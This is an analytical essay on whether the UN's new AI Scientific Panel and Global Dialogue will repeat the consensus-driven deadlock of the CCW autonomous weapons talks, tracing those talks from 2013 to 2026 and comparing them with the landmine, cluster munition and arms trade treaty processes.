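# Will the UN's AI Panel and Global Dialogue Repeat the Deadlock of the Autonomous Weapons Talks?

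## What the UN bodies are and why they are compared

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, created two bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. By the end of 2026, each had finished its first year of work. The Panel had published a preliminary report, and the Dialogue had met once, in Geneva.

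Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva for UN-backed talks on one military use of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. On 21 November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but opposition from a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block negotiations. Mostly the same governments take part in the AI bodies, and the United States has objected to those too, so it is reasonable to ask whether they will get stuck in the same way.

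### The weapons talks in Geneva

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 128 parties. The convention contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in annexed protocols, and the parties can negotiate new ones, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The five protocols so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others, but all parties must agree before a new one is added, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. About every five years the parties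 hold a Review Conference, their main decision-making meeting. The seventh was in November 2026.

Most of the drafting on autonomous weapons happens in a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which the parties set up in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, and any party may send one. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend. The group usually meets for about ten days a year. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the possible content of an agreement, without specifying whether it would be a treaty. The delegations completed that task, and their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a United Nations preparatory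 meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The parties have never given the group a negotiating mandate, a decision that instructs it to negotiate a legally binding text.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) ("the founding resolution"), sets out the design of both AI bodies. The Panel's members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The UN Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. Each year they issue one report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report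 must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means members may present evidence on questions that governments face but may not tell governments what to do. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the United Nations.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes the safety of AI systems, human rights, open-source software and help for countries that lack computing power. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, write a summary, which states cannot block because it does not need their approval. For 2026 the Co-Chairs were the United Nations ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Assembly did not ask for a negotiated declaration. However, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about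 priorities for international AI governance.

The General Assembly confined both bodies to "the non-military domain" in the preamble of their founding resolution, so a government that has lost patience with the Geneva weapons talks cannot take its treaty proposal to the Dialogue or ask the Panel to assess autonomous weapons. The two tracks can still be compared on how governments make decisions and how much the great powers will accept. But the Geneva talks have a harder task. A majority there wants rules on weapons that some of the strongest militaries are developing, while the Assembly asked the AI bodies for a report and a meeting. A smooth first year is therefore weak evidence that the AI bodies would cope with a harder request.

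### Consensus and majority voting

One vote shows how much the two procedures differ. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour, 2 voted against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine). The Inquirer reported that Russia and China were among the 117.

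Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, each member has one vote, and only yes and no votes count towards the majority. The vote on the list of names had 119 such votes, 117 of them yes. An ordinary question needs more than half, which here meant at least 60. "Important questions", which include peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members, need two thirds, which would have meant 80. The list met both requirements. If the 72 members who took no part had all voted no, it would still have passed as an ordinary question, by 117 to 74.

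Now put the same proposal before the CCW, with the same 117 supporters and 2 opponents. The president of the meeting asks whether any party objects. Two do, and the proposal falls. One would have been enough: as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) put it, any single country can thwart an agreement. This is the consensus rule. If Y is the number of states in favour and N the number against, then the three tests are:

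- simple majority: Y > N
- two-thirds majority: Y ≥ 2N
- consensus rule: N = 0

Y does not appear in the last test, so 127 supporters against one objector would fare no better than 117 against two.

Something close to this experiment took place in autumn 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October. Three weeks later, the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate. The match is rough because the memberships differ and voting for a resolution is a smaller commitment than opening treaty talks.

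The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. It does so when no member asks for a vote, which does not mean that every state likes the text. A government with reservations can let a resolution pass and then explain its objections. Any member can also request a recorded vote, which ends the consensus but does not block the resolution. On the morning the Assembly created the AI bodies, it adopted their founding resolution without a vote. The same morning, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Diplomats use the word "consensus"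 in both New York and Geneva, but in New York it only describes how a decision passed, while in Geneva no decision can pass without it.

The General Assembly's majority rules have a much firmer basis in legal text than the CCW's consensus rule. Article 18 of the UN Charter sets the Assembly's majorities, and a United Nations legal opinion holds that the Assembly cannot change them. The CCW's rule, which has delayed a good deal of diplomacy, rests on Article 8 of the convention. That article says new protocols pass "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. The CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer back to Article 8 and do not contain the word "consensus".

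Commentators disagree about how much follows from this. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), accepted that a new protocol needs consensus but thought it a mistake to assume that every lesser decision does too. Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, argued in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) that the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and that in 1995 the UN's lawyers advised that the conference was free to choose a different procedure. She wants a two-thirds rule and believes that a majority of the parties could begin the change. That looks doubtful, because the rule she relies on sets how many states make up a quorum, not how many must agree. The parties can amend their rules only by "a decision of the Conference", which is itself subject to Article 8. The expert group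 has even less room to depart from consensus, because the parties wrote "by consensus" into its mandate, as the meeting report CCW (2025) records.

The choice between consensus and voting also affects bargaining before any vote. Caughley argued that the mere option to vote "concentrates the minds of negotiators" and raises the level at which they compromise, since a holdout who may be outvoted has a reason to settle. Without that option, the pressure to compromise falls on the majority. The case for consensus is that states are more likely to comply with a norm when all of them have agreed to it, which Rosert grants even though she wants to replace the rule.

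Governments may accept majority voting in the Assembly because its decisions have smaller consequences for them. Under Article 10 of the Charter, Assembly resolutions on matters like AI governance are recommendations and do not bind states. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and can set up subsidiary organs, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. The February vote appointed 40 people to the Panel over American objections, but it obliged no government to fund the Panel, read its report or change a law. A CCW protocol would be binding law, though only for the states that chose to join it, so an objector in Geneva is blocking a text that it could decline to sign. Rosert attributes such objections to military interests. A plausible reason for blocking a protocol rather than staying out of it is that it would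 set a standard by which others could judge even the states that had not joined.

### What counts as failure

People who call the Geneva talks a failure can mean three different things: that the talks produced no decision, a decision without substance, or a decision that was ignored.

Deadlock is plainest when talks end without a decision. The expert group's 2020 round ended without an agreed substantive report, and the chair issued a summary instead, according to Digital Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) recounts that a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021.

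An empty decision is one that governments reach by removing content until nobody objects. The last night of the November 2026 conference produced a clear example. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by half past three in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The article appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the same text a "significant achievement", although she conceded that one could also see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported. Decisions can be empty to different degrees, and a fair way to measure this is to compare the final text with what the majority had asked for, and then check whether it requires anybody to do anything new.

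A decision can pass with its content intact and still be ignored by the states that matter most. The United Nations guide to decision-making warns that states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out. The AI bodies clearly face this danger. The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, and before the February vote its delegate told the Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

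The decision rule affects how likely each of these outcomes is. Under the consensus rule, the likely failures are no decision and an empty one, because an objector can block a text or demand concessions for letting it through. Majority voting makes it much harder for a lone objector to prevent a decision, but makes it more likely that the decision will be ignored. It also prevents fewer empty decisions than one might hope, because sponsors of an Assembly resolution usually want it to pass without a vote and will often cut the text to achieve that, even when they have enough votes to win.

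## Ten years of autonomous weapons talks under the consensus rule, 2013 to 2023

Autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights question. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them to the Human Rights Council. The UN's disarmament chief thought the subject belonged with arms control and lobbied governments to move it there. She later recalled, in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that sixteen countries supported moving it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Later in 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal expert meeting on "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch. The mandate was only to discuss these questions.

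Delegations came in large numbers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), as the Stop Killer Robots coalition then called itself, counted 87 states at the first meeting in May 2014, 90 at the second and 94 at the third, in April 2016. Most wanted to continue, but not all. When the parties discussed a second meeting in November 2014, Russia doubted that the talks should go on at all, and India saw no reason to widen the mandate. The Polish chair proposed five days of discussion with documentation, and nobody in the room objected. Yet the final report provided for "up to five days" and did not mention documentation, as Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* points out. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation and has reported on the talks from the start.)

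In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with the expert group and gave it ten days for 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin (2020) explain that the parties deliberately kept this task vague because, after three years, they still disagreed about what the problem was. The group met for only five of its ten days in 2017, a year in which the CCW cancelled meetings for lack of money.

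### The eleven guiding principles

By 2018 governments had proposed four options. Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over the selection and attack of targets. France and Germany offered a political declaration as a compromise. Others wanted states to share good practice in their legal reviews of new weapons. According to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2019), Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States preferred to do nothing for the time being and called any concrete action premature. Russia and the United States did not want to negotiate before the group had a working definition. That November the parties renewed the existing mandate, an outcome that the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer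 Robots Ban* attributes mainly to Russia and a few other countries.

The group did agree on a list of ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines. The CCW parties endorsed the list that November. In short, it provides that:

- (a) the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons;
- (b) humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine;
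- (c) human–machine interaction, which may take various forms and occur at various stages, should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law;
- (d) states must ensure accountability for new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command;
- (e) states that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use;
- (f) they should consider physical security, cybersecurity, and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorists;
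- (g) risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment;
- (h) states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law;
- (i) policymakers should not attribute human qualities to the technology;
- (j) policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology;
- (k) the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

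None of the eleven principles forbids a weapon or specifies how much control a human must have. Several restate duties that states already had, and principles (h) and (j) protect the technology more than they restrict it. Principle (k) was useful to governments that wanted to keep the subject in a forum where they could block decisions. The group's earlier reports had used "human control" as a phrase in its own right, but the United States insisted on removing it from that year's report. The American delegation preferred "human judgement", which is close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive.

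In 2019, the chair and many states wanted to let the group work on the "development" of rules as well as their clarification. Russia objected that the group could not change its own mandate and should leave the matter to the 2021 Review Conference. The parties included "development" anyway, but the word committed them to little. *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, complained that the new mandate left room for "initiatives pointing in radically different directions". The Arms Control Association's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (2019) reported that there was still no agreement to start work on a treaty.

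### The Sixth Review Conference and the lost days of 2022

The group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any other year. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had a two-step plan, described in Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (2022). The Review Conference would record the progress so far in a political declaration, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" regulating the weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the draft mandate even had the group "negotiate" one.

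India, Turkey and the United States argued that the declaration went too far and should keep to wording that everybody had already accepted, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that this would ignore years of work. The United States also disliked the word "instrument", because it suggested a treaty. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. On the last day, 8 December, the delegations cut the report to a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that they had not reached consensus. The chair published the rest as his own summary, which did not commit the delegations to anything.

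The Review Conference the following week therefore had little to adopt except a mandate. Delegations had worked it out behind closed doors, as Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the mandate no longer contained the words "negotiate" or "instrument". Sixteen states, including Brazil, Germany and South Africa, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

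Accounts of who was to blame differ. Bruun singles out Russia. Boulanin adds India and Cuba in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a survey of the talks from the following year. Stop Killer Robots includes the United States and Britain among those responsible, while The Japan Times (2021) lists Japan and the United States first. These lists are compatible because the states resisted different things. Russia opposed most of the text, whereas the United States opposed steps towards a treaty and promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Cuba supported a binding instrument but still objected to most of the draft, so it fits neither description.

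The first session under the new mandate opened on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, arguing that sanctions discriminated against its experts, who could no longer fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. Delegates spent two of the five days debating whether and how to meet. The new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then declared the session informal, which suspended the rules of procedure and let the discussion begin. The group did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

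Governments were closer on substance than this suggests. They submitted ten written proposals that year. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States started from the view that existing law was enough, while most of the other proposals were for new limits. But a majority had come to accept what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Even the United States acknowledged that this could be compatible with its own proposal. Very little of this reached the July report. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most of the chair's draft, and the final version recommended only that the group "intensify" its consideration of proposals. At the annual meeting in November, the parties agreed on little beyond the next year's dates, according to *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022).

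### The 2023 report and a new mandate

The 2023 session is the clearest example of a text being shortened, because Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* compares the chair's draft with the final version.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Objections | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems that, once activated, "identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention" | China found it unclear; Russia said the group had not discussed it enough | No agreed definition |
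| Prohibition | No use if a weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as the law of war requires | Russia wanted to delete the sentence | No use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war |
| Human intervention | Users must be able, where feasible, to "interrupt, disable or otherwise control" the system | The United States and Britain said the law sets no such standard for other weapons | "Control" is needed to uphold the law, without the word "human" |
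| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, clear attribution of responsibility, training, and investigation of incidents | Russia said these were matters for each state; India opposed the investigation mechanism | Training only |

Boulanin remarks that the adopted prohibition is close to a tautology, since it bars states from using weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Still, the report was much better than the 2022 report. It followed the outline of the two-tier approach and, according to Digital Watch, also included a call for states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of the weapons' operations.

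The group could not agree on its next mandate and left the decision to the annual meeting in November. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted treaty negotiations. The United States argued that the existing mandate was flexible enough and had not run its course. It questioned even the chair's compromise, under which the group would "develop a single set of measures". The parties settled on the mandate that governed the talks until 2026. Under it, the group was to draft the "set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and leave the instrument's legal status open. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the group was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025".

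*Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article by supporters of a treaty, describes the mandate as weak and without ambition. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), considered it more focused than its predecessors but found that delegations were already interpreting it differently by March 2024. The more favourable assessment seems right on one point, since the mandate included the word "instrument", with a disclaimer, two years after the United States had resisted it in 2021. After ten years, the parties had moved from discussing questions to formulating the possible contents of an agreement.

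### How a state blocks

A state that does not want a treaty has many chances to slow the talks before anybody asks for a decision on one.

A state's earliest chance to block the talks is in deciding whether and how to meet. Russia used it in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it argued for waiting until everyone could meet in person. The group chose a mix of in-person and remote sessions instead, and Russia stayed away from the September session, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Health restrictions then prevented the November session. A dispute over format can also affect what a report includes months later. In March 2022, the discussions were informal because Russia had refused to adopt the agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 9* (2022) recounts that in July the Russian delegation argued that the report could not reflect the substance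 of those discussions because they had been informal.

States also disagreed about how many days to meet. In November 2018 none of the 88 states present objected to continuing the talks, but Russia alone cut the next year's meetings from ten days to seven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). A year later almost all delegations wanted 30 days over 2020 and 2021. Russia held out for 20, and the parties agreed on 10 for the first year and between 10 and 20 for the second. After the 2021 Review Conference the group got 10 days, although most delegations would have preferred 15 or 20. Russia cited the CCW's poor finances in 2019, and unpaid bills had indeed troubled the convention for years. The scheduled sessions held from 2014 to 2023 came to about 80 days, or eight a year. Chairs made up some of the shortfall with informal sessions, but France complained that these had no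 interpretation, which put some delegations at a disadvantage.

Disputes over definitions used up the remaining days. In 2019, India suggested making the ability to learn or to redefine a mission a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. At a late-night session that August, Russia insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, since many existing weapons already had it. India, Israel and Russia also wanted to confine the talks to "lethal" systems, while the majority pointed out that non-lethal systems can break the law of war too. These disputes are reasonable, but a delegation that insists on a definition first, and can reject every definition, can postpone negotiations for as long as it likes.

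A paragraph deleted from a report on the last evening is missing from the agreed text that the next round starts from. Under its mandates, the group must build on its earlier "recommendations and conclusions", and in 2021 India, Turkey and the United States wanted a declaration based on past consensus. A chair can keep the deleted wording in a summary, but delegations that dislike it can reply that they never agreed to it.

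The most effective way to block a treaty may be to wait for the mandate to run out, because the talks then stop unless the parties agree by consensus to renew it. This suits states that oppose a treaty much better than states that want one, so supporters have repeatedly accepted another discussion mandate to keep the talks going. Supporters also made threats. From 2019, campaigners and some governments warned that they would take the subject to the General Assembly or write a treaty outside the UN. France, India and the United States said they preferred the CCW, so they had a reason to keep it from looking useless. This may help explain why the objectors made concessions and why the wording of the mandates slowly advanced.

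### The case for holding back

The objectors' arguments can be right even if the governments making them have an interest in the outcome. Campaigners tend to treat the arguments as pretexts, and the Arms Control Association notes in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Russia and the United States both had ambitious plans for autonomous weapons.

The main argument was that existing law is enough. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. In 2021 France, Japan, Russia and the United States maintained that the law does not require human involvement as such, and that delegating some tasks to machines could improve compliance. The United States argued that more accurate targeting could spare civilians. The British and American objection of 2023 also has some merit.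 Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but that does not make shells illegal, so a rule specific to autonomous weapons needs further justification.

Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that compliance with the law depends on value judgements that a commander cannot hand over to a machine. The disagreement is partly about what the law already means, which is a reason to clarify it. Some of the objections were also circular. The United States and Britain opposed requirements such as reliability and traceability because the law of war did not contain them, but that reasoning would rule out any new law. As Austria and Mexico pointed out, the CCW exists to develop the law. Boulanin adds that the United States and Britain had already adopted such principles at home. They were apparently resisting an international obligation more than the practice itself.

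In the early years, the objectors had a good point about definitions. States generally agreed in 2019 that autonomy is a matter of degree, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. A careless ban could cover systems that armed forces have used for years without much controversy. Chile answered that negotiators could settle the definition once treaty talks had begun. By 2023, the tenth year of discussions, the demand for more time had become hard to accept. The chair had offered the most widely used working definition, partly to satisfy India and Türkiye, but Russia still called for more discussion.

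Defenders of the CCW also argue that rules without the main military powers would achieve little. The convention's history gives them some support. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, but Syria never joined it, and Human Rights Watch documented 30 new incendiary attacks there in 2018, as Boulanin and colleagues report. A treaty among countries that have no plans to build autonomous weapons might change equally little on the battlefield. This is a good reason to include the powers in the talks, but a weaker reason to let any one of them block the text, because a blocked rule does not restrain the state that blocked it either. The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021) quoted the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, as warning that technology was in danger of "overtaking our deliberations".

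### Why earlier protocols passed

The consensus rule does not always prevent law-making. The CCW parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, stricter rules on landmines in 1996 and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, all by consensus. These texts differed from the autonomous weapons proposals in how much they required of the states that could have blocked them.

The blinding laser protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of other military lasers, so armed forces could keep their rangefinders and target designators. Few had built blinding weapons, and none depended on them. The United States had resisted a ban, and under the consensus rule its opposition could have blocked the protocol, but it changed its policy in September 1995, weeks before the conference adopted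 the text.

The 2003 protocol obliges parties to clear shells, bombs and other munitions left behind after fighting from territory they control, and to record what they have used. Many of its duties apply only where feasible, and it does not ban any weapon. In December 2002 the parties told their experts to negotiate an instrument, and they adopted the result less than a year later. They have never given the autonomous weapons group such an instruction.

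When proposals threatened weapons that armies valued, the CCW produced weaker rules or none. In 1979, 22 countries suggested banning incendiary weapons. The protocol that followed restricts only certain uses, treats ground-launched weapons more leniently than air-dropped ones, and defines incendiary weapons in a way that can exclude white phosphorus. The 1996 landmine rules fell short of a ban, so supporters of a ban concluded a treaty outside the CCW. States have discussed anti-vehicle mines since 2001 without result. In 2014, Belarus, Brazil, China, Pakistan and Russia opposed renewed talks on these mines. Most of them argued that existing law was enough, much as others did about autonomous weapons. Brazil was unusually open about another reason, the cost of adapting or replacing its stocks.

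Autonomy is harder to isolate than a blinding laser because designers can add it to drones, missiles, ships and vehicles, and several of the states with a veto expect it to give them an advantage. The laser protocol weakens the argument that it is too early to act, since governments agreed to it before such weapons were in wide use, but it succeeded by prohibiting something the major powers could do without. China suggested a similar approach in 2018, when it proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons but described them by five characteristics, including that nobody could stop them after activation and that they could evolve. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the ban would not have covered most of the systems that worried other delegations.

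## Taking blocked arms talks to a majority vote, 1997 to 2025

Governments in Geneva could credibly threaten to take autonomous weapons elsewhere because states had already done this with other weapons. In 1997, and again in 2008, a group of willing governments gave up on the CCW and wrote a ban outside the UN. In 2013, supporters of an arms trade treaty that three countries had blocked put it to a vote in the General Assembly. The AI bodies already belong to the Assembly, so their supporters could call a vote without changing forum. The value of that vote would depend on whether a treaty changes what the powers outside it do, which these older cases can help to answer.

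### Landmines and cluster munitions

In the mid-1990s, landmines were commonly estimated to kill or injure about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Soon after the CCW parties agreed on rules that fell short of a ban, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa in October 1996. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban treaty they had not yet negotiated.

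Governments wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in less than three weeks in September 1997. Only those that had endorsed the aim of a total ban on anti-personnel mines could take part fully, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, although the delegates never needed one. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay, among other things. It could not block the text until it got them, as it could have under the CCW's consensus rule, and when it failed to persuade the others, it declined to sign. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

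About 165 states eventually joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty's effect on countries that stayed out is harder to establish. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, but this restraint began before the treaty, and Congress had already stopped exports in 1992. The restraint also had limits, since the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. Russia has laid them in Ukraine on a large scale since 2022.

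In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first members to give notice of withdrawal. All five border Russia, and they were leaving because they did not want to renounce a weapon that Russia was free to use. The treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for. Five departures out of about 165 members in a quarter of a century are not a collapse, but they came from the countries most likely to need the mines. The ban is weaker than its membership suggests because members have left when they felt threatened.

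Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. At the CCW's Third Review Conference in November 2006, about two dozen states wanted to negotiate on them, but the conference agreed only to more discussion. Norway immediately announced its own talks. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 states adopted the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out again.

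The United States then sought a milder CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In November 2011 about 50 states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, rejected it. So the consensus rule has also helped supporters of a ban, in this case by stopping the major producers from setting a lower standard.

American policy on cluster munitions moved towards the treaty and then away from it. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, citing weak demand. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster shells from its stocks to Ukraine, where both sides were using such weapons. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

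### The Arms Trade Treaty

The third case, the Arms Trade Treaty, is closest to the situation of the AI bodies because the whole process took place under the General Assembly. The treaty sets conditions for exporting conventional arms but does not ban any weapon. *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2013) lists the eight categories it covers, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. In 2009, the United States agreed to negotiations on condition that they proceed by consensus. The first conference, in July 2012, broke up after the American delegation asked for more time.

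A second conference met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013, and on the last day Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. The treaty's supporters then asked for a vote in the Assembly, according to Fox News' *UN adopts landmark treaty to regulate multibillion dollar global arms trade*. On 2 April, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three votes against came from the same countries, which had blocked the treaty at the conference "under different voting rules", as RFE/RL put it, but could not block it in the Assembly.

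China, Russia and India abstained, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013). The United States voted in favour and signed in September 2013, but the Senate never ratified the treaty, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would not become a party. China joined in 2020, while Russia and India have not. The UN vote was therefore a poor guide to what each power did later.

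The treaty's effect has been mixed even among its members. Each government applies the export criteria itself, and two members, Britain and France, kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, which campaigners regarded as a breach. If members interpret the rules this loosely, the treaty probably has little influence on a non-member like Russia.

This precedent is also less encouraging for the AI bodies than the speed of the rescue suggests. The three states that blocked the text had few allies and little influence in the arms trade, and the largest arms exporter sided with the majority, whereas the largest AI producer is one of the objectors on AI.

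### Autonomous weapons reach the Assembly

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons began to use the General Assembly in earnest in 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement in its First Committee. This committee deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. It votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

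| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Plenary: for, against, abstaining | Main new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | A call to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

Campaigners announced each result by the number of states in favour, as in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). By that count, support in the committee fell between 2024 and 2025, while Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) called the 166 votes in the 2024 plenary a record. Both the fall and the record mostly reflect attendance. The forum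 post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* names five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose yes votes made up the difference between 161 and 166. In all six votes, between 90% and 93% of the states that voted or abstained were in favour.

The opposition changed more. In 2023 Russia voted no and told the committee that the sponsors were trying to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). India also voted no and China abstained, but the United States voted yes. By 2025 the United States was voting no alongside Russia. It also voted against a related resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text could lead to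 "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The committee approved that resolution, which asked for little more than a three-day meeting and a summary, by 166 votes to 5.

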